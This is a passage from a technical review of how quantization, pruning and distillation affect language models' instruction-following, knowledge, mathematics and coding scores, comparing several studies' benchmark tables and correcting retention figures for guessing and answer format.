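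| Q3_K_S | 77% | 73.9 | 59.3 | 68.3 | 8.96 |

All ten formats with 4 or more bits stay within 1.5 points of the original on IFEval. The standard error of the prompt-level accuracies is about 2 points, so these differences, including the small gains, are too small to be meaningful. Only Q3_K_S, the smallest format, shows a clear drop, keeping 94% of the original score on IFEval, 93% on MMLU and 88% on GSM8K. In this model, instruction-following is therefore about as robust as knowledge, and both are more robust than mathematics.

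Perplexity rises at every step down this table, well before the IFEval score changes. At Q3_K_L, perplexity is already 7% above the original model's, while the IFEval score is unchanged. Perplexity shows the change earlier partly because it is averaged over a great many tokens, whereas IFEval has only 541 prompts. In the pruned models of Salim and colleagues, the order was reversed.

An early signal such as perplexity does not necessarily predict benchmark scores well. Three of Kurt's 5-bit formats have the same perplexity of 7.43, but their GSM8K scores range from 75.7 to 79.1. Nominal bit width is also an imprecise guide, since the three 3-bit formats differ by more than 5 points on IFEval.

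### Four-bit models from 7B to 70B

To test whether this robustness extends to other models, Ning and colleagues ran the full IFEval on six instruct models and their compressed versions. The 4-bit versions use AWQ, GPTQ or BitsAndBytes, a library that quantizes the weights when the model loads. The pruned versions have half of their main attention and MLP weights set to zero, either anywhere in a matrix or in the 2:4 pattern. Each cell below gives strict prompt-level accuracy followed by strict instruction-level accuracy.

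| Model | Original | 4-bit versions | 50% unstructured | 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 / 79.3 | 70.8–72.1 / 78.7–79.6 | 63.6 / 73.0 | 45.5 / 58.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 / 82.4 | 71.7–74.1 / 80.1–81.9 | 67.5 / 75.4 | 39.4 / 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.7 / 84.4 | 77.6–78.9 / 84.1–85.0 | 74.3 / 81.1 | 58.6 / 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 43.1 / 53.7 | 35.5–42.1 / 47.1–53.1 | 26.4 / 36.9 | 21.1 / 31.9 |
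| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0 / 85.9 | 77.5–80.6 / 84.5–86.8 | 76.0 / 82.4 | 68.2 / 76.4 |
| Llama-70B | 83.4 / 88.5 | 81.5–84.5 / 87.1–89.5 | 80.8 / 86.5 | 71.4 / 78.3 |

Of the seventeen 4-bit versions, sixteen lose at most 3 points of prompt-level accuracy, and five score slightly higher than the original. The 4-bit versions also keep between 93% and 99% of the original models' scores on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice test of knowledge in many school and university subjects. Ning and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

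The exception is DeepSeek-V2-Lite with AWQ, which lost 7.6 points, or 18% of its score. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found that such models may be harder to quantize. In another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen-3-30-A3B, GPTQ raised perplexity from 6.09 to 8.10 and AWQ to 8.70. The architecture cannot be the whole explanation, because the BitsAndBytes version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lost less than 1 point on IFEval.

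Von Rad and colleagues also tested quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on IFBench, which has 300 prompts and is much harder than IFEval. The original Llama passes 85 prompts, the AWQ version 85, the GPTQ version 76 and the SmoothQuant version, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, 82. The original Qwen passes 90, the AWQ version 90, the GPTQ version 82 and the SmoothQuant version 86. GPTQ looks a little worse in both models, but the 95% confidence interval for the share of its original score that Llama keeps with GPTQ runs from 66% to 113%, which is too wide to establish a loss.

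### Small models at 4 bits

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, quantized twelve instruct models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They identify instruction-following and resisting false claims as weak points of quantized models, based on comparisons with smaller models at full precision. For instance, a 4-bit Llama-2-13B beats the original Llama-2-7B on most tests but scores about 33 on IFEval, compared with 35 for the smaller model.

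That comparison is weak evidence of how fragile instruction-following is. The original 13B model led the 7B model by only 2 points on IFEval, so a loss of 4 points reversed the order. The losses within each model are more informative. The table gives each model's original score followed by its score at 4 bits.

| Model | Method | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | 45.4 → 40.2 | 33.4 → 8.0 | 41.6 → 25.6 |
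| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | 45.4 → 40.5 | 33.4 → 18.0 | 41.6 → 31.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 59.6 → 57.9 | 64.5 → 60.2 | 53.6 → 52.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | 59.6 → 58.9 | 64.5 → 61.4 | 53.6 → 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPTQ | 68.1 → 66.9 | 76.7 → 72.3 | 50.1 → 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AWQ | 68.1 → 66.3 | 76.7 → 73.4 | 50.1 → 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPTQ | 82.3 → 81.4 | 88.7 → 89.5 | 75.5 → 73.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | AWQ | 82.3 → 81.3 | 88.7 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 75.2 |

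With GPTQ, the 1B model keeps only 62% of its IFEval score, compared with 88% of its MMLU score and 24% of its GSM8K score. At 8 bits, it shows no visible IFEval loss with either FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, or SmoothQuant. For models of 3B and larger, the 4-bit losses on IFEval in the table are about 2 points or less. The loss also depends on the GPTQ implementation, since a second one lowered the 8B model's IFEval score by 5.3 points instead of 2.1.

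The largest IFEval drop in the study is in the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, which falls from 76.2 to 47.5 with AWQ but only to 72.9 with GPTQ. This result calls for caution because Lee and colleagues did not measure the original 405B model themselves, and the AWQ version still does well on knowledge and mathematics. Either AWQ damaged only instruction-following, or something went wrong in that one test, such as the prompt format or the stopping rule. Telling which would require examining the model's answers. A large drop in one combination of model and method does not show that very large models are fragile at 4 bits.

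Lee and colleagues also state that perplexity does not show the accuracy losses at 4 bits, but they report no perplexity scores to support this. In Kurt's study, which does report them, perplexity rises before the benchmark scores fall.

Other evidence suggests that 4-bit quantization need not be so harmful, even at 1 billion parameters. Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation Patterns in Quantized Small Language Models*, tested seven instruct models with 1 to 4 billion parameters in the 4-bit NF4 format. On average, they lost just under 3% of their strict prompt-level IFEval accuracy, about 3% of their score on ARC-Challenge (the harder ARC science questions), about 8% on GSM8K and about 16% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Code declined most in several models, but the order in which abilities ranked by loss varied considerably between models.

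Llama-3.2-1B lost only 4.5% of its IFEval score with NF4 in Rahimov's test, against 25% with AWQ and 38% with GPTQ in the study by Lee and colleagues, all at the same nominal bit width. Model size and bit width alone therefore do not determine the loss. NF4, unlike AWQ and GPTQ, needs no calibration text, but the studies also differ in software, prompting and the IFEval accuracy they report. The largest loss in Rahimov's results, 11.8% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is only modestly outside what chance could produce with 541 prompts.

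### Removing half the weights

Pruning does more damage in the tests by Ning and colleagues. At 50% unstructured sparsity, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lose about a tenth of their prompt-level IFEval accuracy. The loss is 6% in Qwen2.5-14B, 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and 3% in Llama-70B, where it is too small to distinguish from noise. DeepSeek-V2-Lite again loses much more, at 39%.

The 2:4 pattern removes the same share of weights as unstructured pruning but lowers scores far more. Llama-3.1-8B loses 47% of its score, and even the 32B and 70B models lose about 15%. The pattern removes two weights from every group of four, even when three or four of them matter, whereas unstructured pruning can leave such a group intact and remove more weights from elsewhere.

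These losses are milder than those Salim and colleagues measured with stepwise pruning, where an 8B model lost 45% of its IFEval score after 30% pruning. They removed whole attention heads and neurons, whereas Ning and colleagues used SparseGPT, which removes individual weights. Pruning ratios are therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of pruning was used.

In most of these models, instruction-following is not the first ability to decline. The table gives raw retention at 50% unstructured sparsity. The scores are strict prompt-level accuracy for IFEval, flexible-match accuracy for GSM8K, and the share of programs that work on the first attempt for HumanEval.

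| Model | IFEval | C-Eval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-16B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Llama-70B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

After pruning, all six models keep a larger share of their IFEval score than of their HumanEval score, and five keep a larger share of their IFEval score than of their C-Eval score. With the 2:4 pattern, the HumanEval comparison still holds for all six models and the C-Eval comparison for four. These results count against the claim that knowledge outlasts instruction-following under pruning.

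However, two features of the study may favor IFEval. First, Ning and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on Alpaca, a collection of English instructions with answers, so the method could identify which weights matter for responding to instructions. Second, C-Eval is in Chinese, and pruning with English calibration text may damage a model's Chinese as well as its knowledge. The C-Eval score does not distinguish between these two kinds of damage.

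### The gap between prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy

Prompt-level accuracy falls further than instruction-level accuracy in every pruned model. Under the 2:4 pattern, Llama-3.1-8B keeps 64% of its instruction-level score but only 53% of its prompt-level score. Ning and colleagues interpret this as a loss of coordination, in which the compressed model still recognizes individual requirements but is less able to meet all of them in one response.

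The scoring rule alone would produce such a gap, because missing any one constraint fails the whole prompt. A rough calculation shows how large the gap should be if compression only lowers the success rate on each constraint. Let $p$ be the instruction-level accuracy and approximate the prompt-level accuracy as

$$P\approx p^{\,k},$$

where $k$ depends on how many constraints the prompts contain and how much the failures cluster together. The original Llama-3.1-8B has $p=0.824$ and $P=0.747$, which gives $k\approx1.51$. With the 2:4 pattern $p$ drops to 0.525, so the formula predicts $P\approx0.525^{1.51}\approx0.38$. The measured value is 0.394.

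For each of the other five models, the same calculation with that model's own $k$ comes within 2 points of the measured accuracy, or about one standard error. A general drop in the success rate per constraint is therefore enough to explain the gap. The figures show no sign of a separate problem with coordination, but they do not rule one out.

The prompt-level figure is still more relevant to users. Someone who asks for a JSON object of under 100 words needs both constraints met, and a model that has lost a third of its instruction-level accuracy will fail such requests about half the time or more.

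### The knowledge bias in UNICOMP

Von Rad and colleagues, by contrast, describe a "knowledge bias" in pruned models, in which compression largely preserves factual recall while multi-step reasoning, multilingual ability and instruction-following decline more. They see quantization as a partial exception.

The knowledge score averages retention on five multiple-choice tests. The reasoning score combines GSM8K, the harder MATH-500 problems and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The instruction-following score is loose prompt-level accuracy on IFBench. The table gives percent retention for the pruned and distilled models, with a separate column for MMLU, one of the five knowledge tests.

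| Model | Method | Knowledge average | MMLU alone | Reasoning | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 50% | 84 | 66 | 40 | 73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 50% | 86 | 79 | 48 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wanda, 2:4 | 61 | 45 | 31 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 68 | 46 | 30 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Minitron-Depth | 92 | 99 | 47 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Minitron-Width | 95 | 94 | 61 | 45 |
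| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 50% | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 50% | 93 | 93 | 76 | 69 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanda, 2:4 | 83 | 76 | 51 | 71 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SparseGPT, 2:4 | 85 | 77 | 47 | 73 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 90 | 57 | 91 |

Reasoning is clearly fragile, retaining less of its original score than instruction-following in seven of the eight pruned models. The evidence that instruction-following is more fragile than knowledge is weaker. In Llama pruned with SparseGPT at 50%, IFBench retention is slightly higher than the knowledge average, and the 95% intervals of the two scores overlap in six of the eight pruned models. Those intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the original and compressed models' results as independent although both models answered the same 300 prompts. Even so, the test is noisy, since Qwen pruned with SparseGPT passes more prompts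 with the harsher 2:4 pattern (66) than at 50% unstructured sparsity (62).

The knowledge average includes HellaSwag and PIQA, which test commonsense judgments about everyday situations more than stored facts. Llama pruned with Wanda at 50% keeps 94% of its PIQA score but 66% of its MMLU score. Three of the four pruned Llama models keep less of their MMLU score than of their IFBench score, while the pruned Qwen models keep more. For Llama, the knowledge bias therefore partly reflects the choice of tests, even before correcting for guessing.

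Results from smaller models mildly support the claim that compression harms instruction-following more than knowledge. In Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 50% pruning lowers the IFBench score by 11% to 21% and the knowledge average by 9% to 12%. The 4-bit versions lose less than 5% on either measure.

Pruning damage is visible in perplexity. For Llama-3.1-8B, pruning raises perplexity from 5.61 to 7.73 with SparseGPT and to 8.61 with Wanda, while quantization raises it to 5.75 with GPTQ and 6.14 with AWQ. Von Rad and colleagues list this model under "Base" in their perplexity results, so these figures may come from the version without instruction tuning.

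They also tested whether one part of the network causes the bias. They pruned only the attention weights, only the MLP weights, only the first half of the layers, or only the second half, removing 9.62% of the network's weights each time. Knowledge retention stayed above 92% in all four cases, while IFBench retention fell to between 27% and 40%. They conclude that the bias does not depend on where the network is pruned.

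These numbers are hard to reconcile with the paper's main results. In Llama-3.1-8B, 9.62% of the weights in the pruned matrices is almost exactly half of the attention weights. The main experiment removed half of the attention weights and half of the MLP weights, yet between 73% and 88% of the IFBench score remained. Removing far fewer weights should not do several times the damage. The setups probably differ in some unreported way, and until someone explains the difference, the 9.62% experiment is poor evidence about where the ability resides.

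### Calibrating on reasoning problems

By default, SparseGPT and Wanda use web text from C4 to select which weights to remove. Von Rad and colleagues suspected that using C4 contributes to the knowledge bias, so they repeated the SparseGPT runs with equal numbers of training examples from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge.

The pruned models improved at mathematics. Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55.0, compared with 76.8 for the original model, and Qwen's MATH-500 score rose from 43.2 to 59.0. Llama's gain is the "up to 50%" relative improvement that von Rad and colleagues report. The models did not lose much knowledge. Llama's MMLU score rose from 48.3 to 56.9, while Qwen's barely changed and its HellaSwag score fell by 4 points.

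Quantized models responded differently to the new calibration text. With AWQ, reasoning scores changed little, apart from a gain of nearly 5 points for Llama on GSM8K, but Qwen's HellaSwag score fell from 79.6 to 54.7. Calibrating on a narrow set of problems can evidently harm a quantized model that was already performing well.

The experiment leaves open what happens to instruction-following, because von Rad and colleagues did not run IFBench on the recalibrated models. Comparing their results with those of Ning and colleagues gives a hint. Both groups pruned Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, one using C4 and the other using Alpaca instructions:

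| Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT | Calibrated on C4 (von Rad and colleagues) | Calibrated on Alpaca (Ning and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following, 50% unstructured | 88% (IFBench) | 90% (IFEval) |
| Instruction-following, 2:4 | 52% (IFBench) | 53% (IFEval) |
| GSM8K, 50% unstructured | 48% | 64% |

Instruction-following retention is nearly the same whether the calibration text is web text or instructions, while GSM8K retention differs by 16 percentage points. Salim and colleagues saw a similar contrast between books and mathematics problems. The comparison is only suggestive because IFBench and IFEval differ in difficulty and the IFBench interval is wide. Differences between the two benchmarks could easily hide an effect of instruction data. A direct test would prune one model twice, with and without instructions in the calibration text, and score both versions on the same benchmark.

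### Distilled models

The strongest support for the knowledge bias comes from distillation. NVIDIA made the two Minitron models by removing about half the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, either by deleting layers or by narrowing them, and then training the result to imitate the original. The Minitron models keep more than 90% of the original's average knowledge score but less than half of its IFBench score, and here the confidence intervals are far apart.

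The results are very different for Low-Rank Clone, which compresses the original model's weights gradually during distillation. Its 4B version of Qwen-2.5-7B passes 82 IFBench prompts, compared with the original's 90, even though it trained on only about 20 billion tokens and Minitron trained on about 200 billion. Von Rad and colleagues attribute this to the gentler pruning, but the two methods also started from different models and used different training data. Low-Rank Clone also did less well on the two 3B models, whose compressed versions keep only 60% and 41% of the original IFBench scores.

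Ning and colleagues left distillation out of their survey because a distilled model differs from its original in architecture, data and training objective as well as in size, which makes it hard to attribute a loss on IFBench to compression. If the distillation data consist mostly of ordinary text, the training will restore knowledge and fluency better than the ability to keep to a word limit. The low Minitron scores may therefore be due more to the training after pruning than to the pruning itself.

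### Comparing losses on different scales

The surveys report different instruction-following scores even for the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It scores 78.9 in Kurt's study, 74.7 in the one by Ning and colleagues, 50.1 in the one by Lee and colleagues, and 28.3 on IFBench. The choice among the four IFEval accuracies explains the difference between the first two scores, since Kurt's strict prompt-level accuracy is 73.8, close to Ning and colleagues' 74.7. It can't explain the score of 50.1, which is lower than all four of Kurt's accuracies. A different prompt format is one possible cause.

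Retention removes the difference in starting level but does not put the abilities on a common scale, because guessing and answer format affect some tests more than others. Perplexity is even harder to compare because it has no upper limit. In Kurt's smallest format, perplexity is 22% higher and the IFEval score is 6% lower, but these percentages do not establish which ability suffered more.

Surveys also cannot isolate a cause, because the methods they compare differ in rounding or pruning rule, calibration text and software all at once. A survey can show that 2:4 pruning lowers IFEval scores more than AWQ does, but not whether the pruned model no longer represents the instruction, represents it but fails to act on it, or has become worse at producing text of any kind.

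The surveys usually compare 4-bit quantization with 50% pruning, but these settings also differ in how much memory they save. Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits reduces it to roughly a third of its original size. In the measurements by von Rad and colleagues, the pruned versions still take up the full 15 GB on disk because the files store the zeros, and at 50% unstructured sparsity they run barely faster than the original. The 2:4 pattern raises throughput by about 70%, but this model loses roughly half of its instruction-following ability. For a developer who mainly needs to save memory, 4-bit quantization is therefore the better option, since it makes the model smaller and damages it less than pruning does.

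## Whether the ranking survives correction for guessing and answer format

The tests that compressed models seem to pass are usually scored differently from those they seem to fail. Knowledge tests are mostly multiple choice, so a model that only guesses still scores 25% with four options and 50% with two. IFEval, function calling and mathematics require a written answer, and a program often rejects a correct answer in the wrong form. For instance, von Rad and colleagues rank knowledge above reasoning and instruction-following, but they use only multiple-choice tests for knowledge and a different format for instruction-following.

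Such a ranking could reflect differences between the tests rather than between the abilities. To separate these effects, Wang and Bagci asked damaged models the same questions in several answer formats.

### Sixteen tasks in four answer formats

Wang and Bagci tested eight instruct models from five families, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They applied seven kinds of damage at several strengths each, for more than 1,100 conditions in total. Four kinds are random: adding noise to the weights, setting weights to zero, switching off MLP neurons and removing layers. The other three are Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, all calibrated on web text from C4. They registered their predictions and pass thresholds in advance, although some of the later tests reused outputs they already had.

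Ten of the sixteen tasks come from benchmarks such as MMLU and BoolQ (yes/no questions). A program generated the other six, which include adding two-digit numbers, naming capital cities and copying a nonsense word. Each task has 300 questions, and only the final instruction changes between formats.

For each combination of task and format, $m$, Wang and Bagci compute the chance-corrected retention $c_m$ and fit

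$$c_m(d)\approx\exp(-n_m\,h(d)).$$

Here $d$ is the dose of damage, and $h(d)$ is its strength, which is the same for every task and format in that model. The fragility exponent $n_m$ sets how fast the corrected score for one combination of task and format declines as the strength grows. If the damage leaves one combination with 90% of its corrected score, a combination with twice the exponent keeps $0.9^2=81\%$.

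The table gives the median exponents relative to choosing from a list. Its last column applies the compression exponents to a case where choosing keeps 90%.

| Format | Correct output for the capital of Japan | Exponent, compression | Exponent, random damage | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Tokyo is the most probable option | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| Bare answer | Tokyo | 1.4 | 1.5 | 86% |
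| JSON | {"answer": "Tokyo"} | 2.1 | 2.5 | 80% |
| Answer written twice | Tokyo, Tokyo | 6.5 | 8.3 | 50% |

Under compression, the formats failed in this order in 19 of 21 combinations of model and method. Averaged over all the damage, the share of ability kept differed by 0.42 between choosing the answer and writing it twice. A comparison between a multiple-choice test and a strictly formatted one can therefore show a large gap even if the underlying ability is the same. The choice of task mattered about as much. The share kept differed by 0.33 between the first and last quarters of the tasks when Wang and Bagci sorted them by how strongly the undamaged model preferred the right answer, and by 0.44 when they sorted them by how much ability survived, which inflates the figure.

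Changing the answer format barely changed the task ranking. Separate task and format effects together explained a median of 89% of the variance in the logarithms of the exponents. Within the same model, tasks also ranked similarly under compression and random damage, with a median correlation of 0.875. Between models, the rankings agreed closely under Wanda and SparseGPT (correlations above 0.92) but not under GPTQ (0.095).

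Different kinds of knowledge fall at different places in this ranking. Capitals of well-known countries were among the most robust items in every model, while MMLU questions on subjects such as history and nutrition were more fragile than the average task. Any claim that knowledge outlasts instruction-following therefore depends on which facts the test covers.

The exponents also have some predictive value. Wang and Bagci estimated the damage to a compressed model from four tasks, then predicted its accuracy on the other twelve with a median error of 0.11 to 0.12. Assuming that every ability declines equally gave an error of 0.20 to 0.21. The prediction still missed their registered target of 0.10.

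The gap between choosing and writing a bare answer is less secure than it appears in the table, because it depends on the chance score for written answers. A damaged model asked for an option letter may still print a random letter and be right a quarter of the time, or it may print something else and always be wrong. Wang and Bagci set the chance score to the guessing rate for written answers to questions with listed options or yes/no answers, and to zero for other written answers. When they set it to zero for all written answers, choosing was more robust than writing in only five of the eight models, below their registered threshold of seven.

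### Right answers in the wrong form

The written-twice format is more fragile mostly because of its template. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in this format were responses that broke the template, and 79% of those responses still contained the correct answer. With bare answers, only 0.2% of errors were of this kind. When a damaged model failed a question in the written-twice format, it answered the same question correctly in bare form 69% of the time. The reverse happened in only 1% to 4% of cases.

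Wang and Bagci also rescored the responses for content alone, accepting right answers whether or not they followed the template. With this scoring, under random damage, the exponent for writing the answer twice fell from 8.3 to 1.9 times the exponent for choosing, and the exponent for JSON fell from 2.5 to 1.6 times. This scoring is lenient because, for questions without listed options, it accepts the right answer anywhere in the response.

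Here, "template" also covers more than layout. In 54% of the failures, the model kept the two-part form but filled it with the wrong parts. This is consistent with the 83% figure only if a response such as "Tokyo, Japan" counts as a broken template. Many of these models evidently still produced two items separated by a comma but no longer repeated the answer.

Function calling shows a similar pattern. Format failures made up 68% of the errors caused by damage to the model, and 77% of the responses with format failures had the right function and arguments. The task's measured fragility was 2.3 times as high under strict scoring as under scoring for content alone.

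*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) independently supports the format objection. It takes questions that the original model answers correctly both in open form and as multiple choice, then asks them again after pruning the model. Pruned models often still chose the right option but failed to write the answer in open form. The correct first token had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth in the model's ranking, and searching several candidate continuations often recovered the answer. Smaller Qwen models more often lost the ability to recognize the right option too.

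The GSM8K scores from Ning and colleagues show how misleading the strict match, which requires the answer marker, can be.

| Model | Version | Strict match | Flexible match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | original | 33.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 16.9 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% unstructured | 43.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2:4 | 40.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | original | 79.9 | 84.5 |
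| Llama-3.1-8B | 2:4 | 10.8 | 11.7 |

Qwen's strict-match math score halves under GPTQ and rises under pruning, but its flexible-match score falls slightly under GPTQ and further under pruning. The original Qwen usually leaves out the answer marker that the strict match requires, so its strict score mostly measures how it formats answers. In Llama, both scores collapse under the 2:4 pattern, so missing markers cannot explain that loss.

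Repeated sampling on HumanEval also suggests that the form of the first answer doesn't explain all of the loss. With 2:4 pruning, Qwen2.5-7B solves 17% of the programming problems on an average attempt, compared with 70% for the original. Given 100 attempts per problem, the pruned model solves 38% at least once, still less than half of the original's 86%.

### The audit of published rankings

Wang and Bagci also tested whether the rankings in other papers survive these corrections. They examined 20 studies of damaged models and could recompute a ranking of tasks by fragility for 13 of them. In nine of those 13, the differences between tasks shrank, vanished or reversed when Wang and Bagci corrected for chance or compared only tasks with the same answer format.

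In one study, Shrestha and colleagues removed layers from their models and then retrained them. The retrained models kept 81% to 91% of their scores on classification benchmarks but only 46% to 63% on generation. Correcting for chance narrowed the gap in retention from 27–40 percentage points to 6–25.

After correction, the gap between the GSM8K and MMLU losses in *Evaluating Quantized Large Language Models* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) shrank only at some model sizes. At 3 bits, the corrected losses on GSM8K and MMLU were close for a 7B model (42% and 38%) and a 70B model (14% and 10%), but for a 13B model the loss on GSM8K was twice as large (34% and 17%).

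Scoring does not fully explain the fragility of mathematics, however. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed 20% of a model's layers. Its GSM8K score fell from 50.0 to 10.6, while its MMLU score held up. The MMLU score held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, so that both tests required generated text.

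The audit is weaker evidence about compression than the count of nine suggests. Of the four reversals Wang and Bagci describe in detail, three concern longer prompts, flipped bits or hardware faults. They also read some values off figures, with errors of up to three points. The audit does not include the studies by Salim, Dhoka, Martra, Ning or von Rad and their colleagues, so it does not directly test whether instruction-following falls first.

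### What a broken model scores on IFEval

Instruction-following scores are harder to correct for chance than multiple-choice scores. IFEval has no fixed guessing rate, and researchers usually set its chance score to zero, even though a model that ignores every instruction still meets some constraints.

A broken model can probably meet some of the constraints listed by Zhou and colleagues easily. A model that repeats one short phrase until it reaches the length limit uses no commas, avoids most forbidden words and easily exceeds a minimum word count. A model that stops after a few words stays under any maximum. Broken text is much less likely to contain a title in double angle brackets, a prescribed closing phrase, valid JSON or two responses separated by six asterisks. Many IFEval prompts contain only one constraint, so a broken model can pass a prompt by meeting an easy one.

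Measured scores roughly indicate the size of this floor. The base models Martra tested, pruned or not, passed between 9% and 18% of the prompts under strict scoring. Salim and colleagues average all four IFEval accuracies, which gives higher numbers for the same behavior. For example, in Ning and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 2:4 pruning passes 21% of the prompts under strict scoring, but its four accuracies average 28%. On Salim and colleagues' scale, Martra's range would be roughly 15% to 25%.

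Salim and colleagues' 3B model scores 0.281 on IFEval after 50% pruning with BookCorpus as calibration text, and more than half of its answers are degenerate. This score is probably higher than a model would get by chance alone, because some of the remaining answers may follow their instructions. A version that they distilled before pruning scored 0.254.

Results from undamaged models also suggest that the floor varies by constraint type. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) combined up to twelve constraints in one prompt and measured pass rates for 36 constraint types in 15 models. For four types, the pass rate barely fell as constraints were added. With eight or more constraints, the pass rate for those four types averaged 34.5%. However, overloading a model differs from damaging it. A formula with a floor also predicted the overall results no better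 than one without.

### The 3B model's scores after correction

Salim and colleagues do not correct their scores for guessing, but one can do so from their published results. The following calculation, which is not in their paper, uses the 3B model with BookCorpus as calibration text, a chance score of 0.25 for the average of MMLU and ARC, and the high IFEval floor of 0.28.

At 30% pruning, the knowledge score falls from 0.545 to 0.368 and IFEval from 0.764 to 0.532. Raw retention is almost the same for both, at 0.68 and 0.70. The corrected values are

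$$\frac{0.368-0.25}{0.545-0.25}=0.40,\qquad \frac{0.532-0.28}{0.764-0.28}=0.52.$$

Instruction-following therefore keeps more of its original level than knowledge does, even with a floor that probably understates its retention. With a floor of 0.20, its retention would be 0.59.

| Pruning ratio | Knowledge, raw | Knowledge, corrected | IFEval, raw | IFEval, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
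| 20% | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

The last row can't be used to judge the order, because the floor of 0.28 is this model's own score at 50% pruning. At 10% and 40%, the two corrected values are too close to rank.

Results are similar with the other calibration texts. In ten of the fifteen settings without further training, raw retention is lower for IFEval than for knowledge. Correcting only the knowledge score for guessing reverses the order in all ten. When IFEval is also corrected for its floor of 0.28, its retention is lower than that of knowledge in four settings, three at 50% pruning and one at 40%. The apparent advantage of knowledge in this model therefore comes mostly from guessing.

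Mathematics is different. GSM8K answers are numbers that a model can rarely guess, so the correction hardly changes its early collapse with BookCorpus.

The main result for the 8B model is harder to correct for guessing because Salim and colleagues describe its knowledge scores only in outline. Seven of the nine knowledge benchmarks have a guessing rate of about 25% and two have 50%, for an average of about 0.31. If the unpruned model averages 0.70, guessing alone would achieve 44% of its score, so the "more than half" that remains at 50% pruning could be little better than guessing.

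At 30% pruning, IFEval retention is 0.55. If knowledge declines linearly, its raw retention would be about 0.70 to 0.75 at that level. Correcting for guessing would lower this to between 0.47 and 0.56, and assuming an IFEval floor of 0.15 would lower IFEval retention to 0.44. These estimates are too rough to reverse the published ranking, but they remove most of the large gap between knowledge and instruction-following.

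### IFEval among the short-answer tasks

Wang and Bagci provide more direct evidence against the claim that instruction-following falls first. They tested four of their models, damaged by noise or Wanda pruning, on 200 IFEval prompts and ranked IFEval's robustness against that of every other combination of task and format in the same model. IFEval was in the most robust quarter in every case, between the 9th and 24th percentile (0 is the most robust).

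In the test of long-answer tasks, too few tasks kept their place in the ranking to meet the registered threshold of 75%. IFEval did not cause the failure, since its positions differed by at most 15 percentile points and the test allowed 25. Still, the paper limits its general claims to short answers, and it tested only two kinds of damage, so its results don't show where IFEval would rank under quantization or the removal of heads and neurons.

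The comparison also favors IFEval in one respect, because up to about half of the other combinations use the fragile JSON and written-twice formats. If all of those were more fragile than IFEval, removing them would at most double its percentile, to between 18 and 48, so instruction-following would still rank in the more robust half.

Using a chance score of zero also makes IFEval look less fragile. If a model's IFEval score falls from 0.75 to 0.50, subtracting a floor of 0.15 makes the fragility exponent 1.3 times as large, and subtracting a floor of 0.25 makes it 1.7 times as large. These changes are comparable to the difference between choosing an answer and writing it. They could move IFEval towards the middle of the ranking, but probably not to the fragile end.

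### A fragile template and a robust average

In the most fragile of the four formats, the model must write the answer twice, separated by a comma. This seems odd, because IFEval consists entirely of simple instructions like this one and is among the more robust tests.

The result also complicates the objection about answer format. A correct answer in a broken template is only a scoring problem in a test of knowledge, but it is the relevant failure in a test of instruction-following. A model that replies "Tokyo" instead of "Tokyo, Tokyo" knows the fact but has not followed the instruction. Wang and Bagci's format experiment therefore supports a narrow version of Salim and colleagues' claim, that models lose exact output templates before they lose the knowledge needed to fill them. Their IFEval result counts against the broader version.

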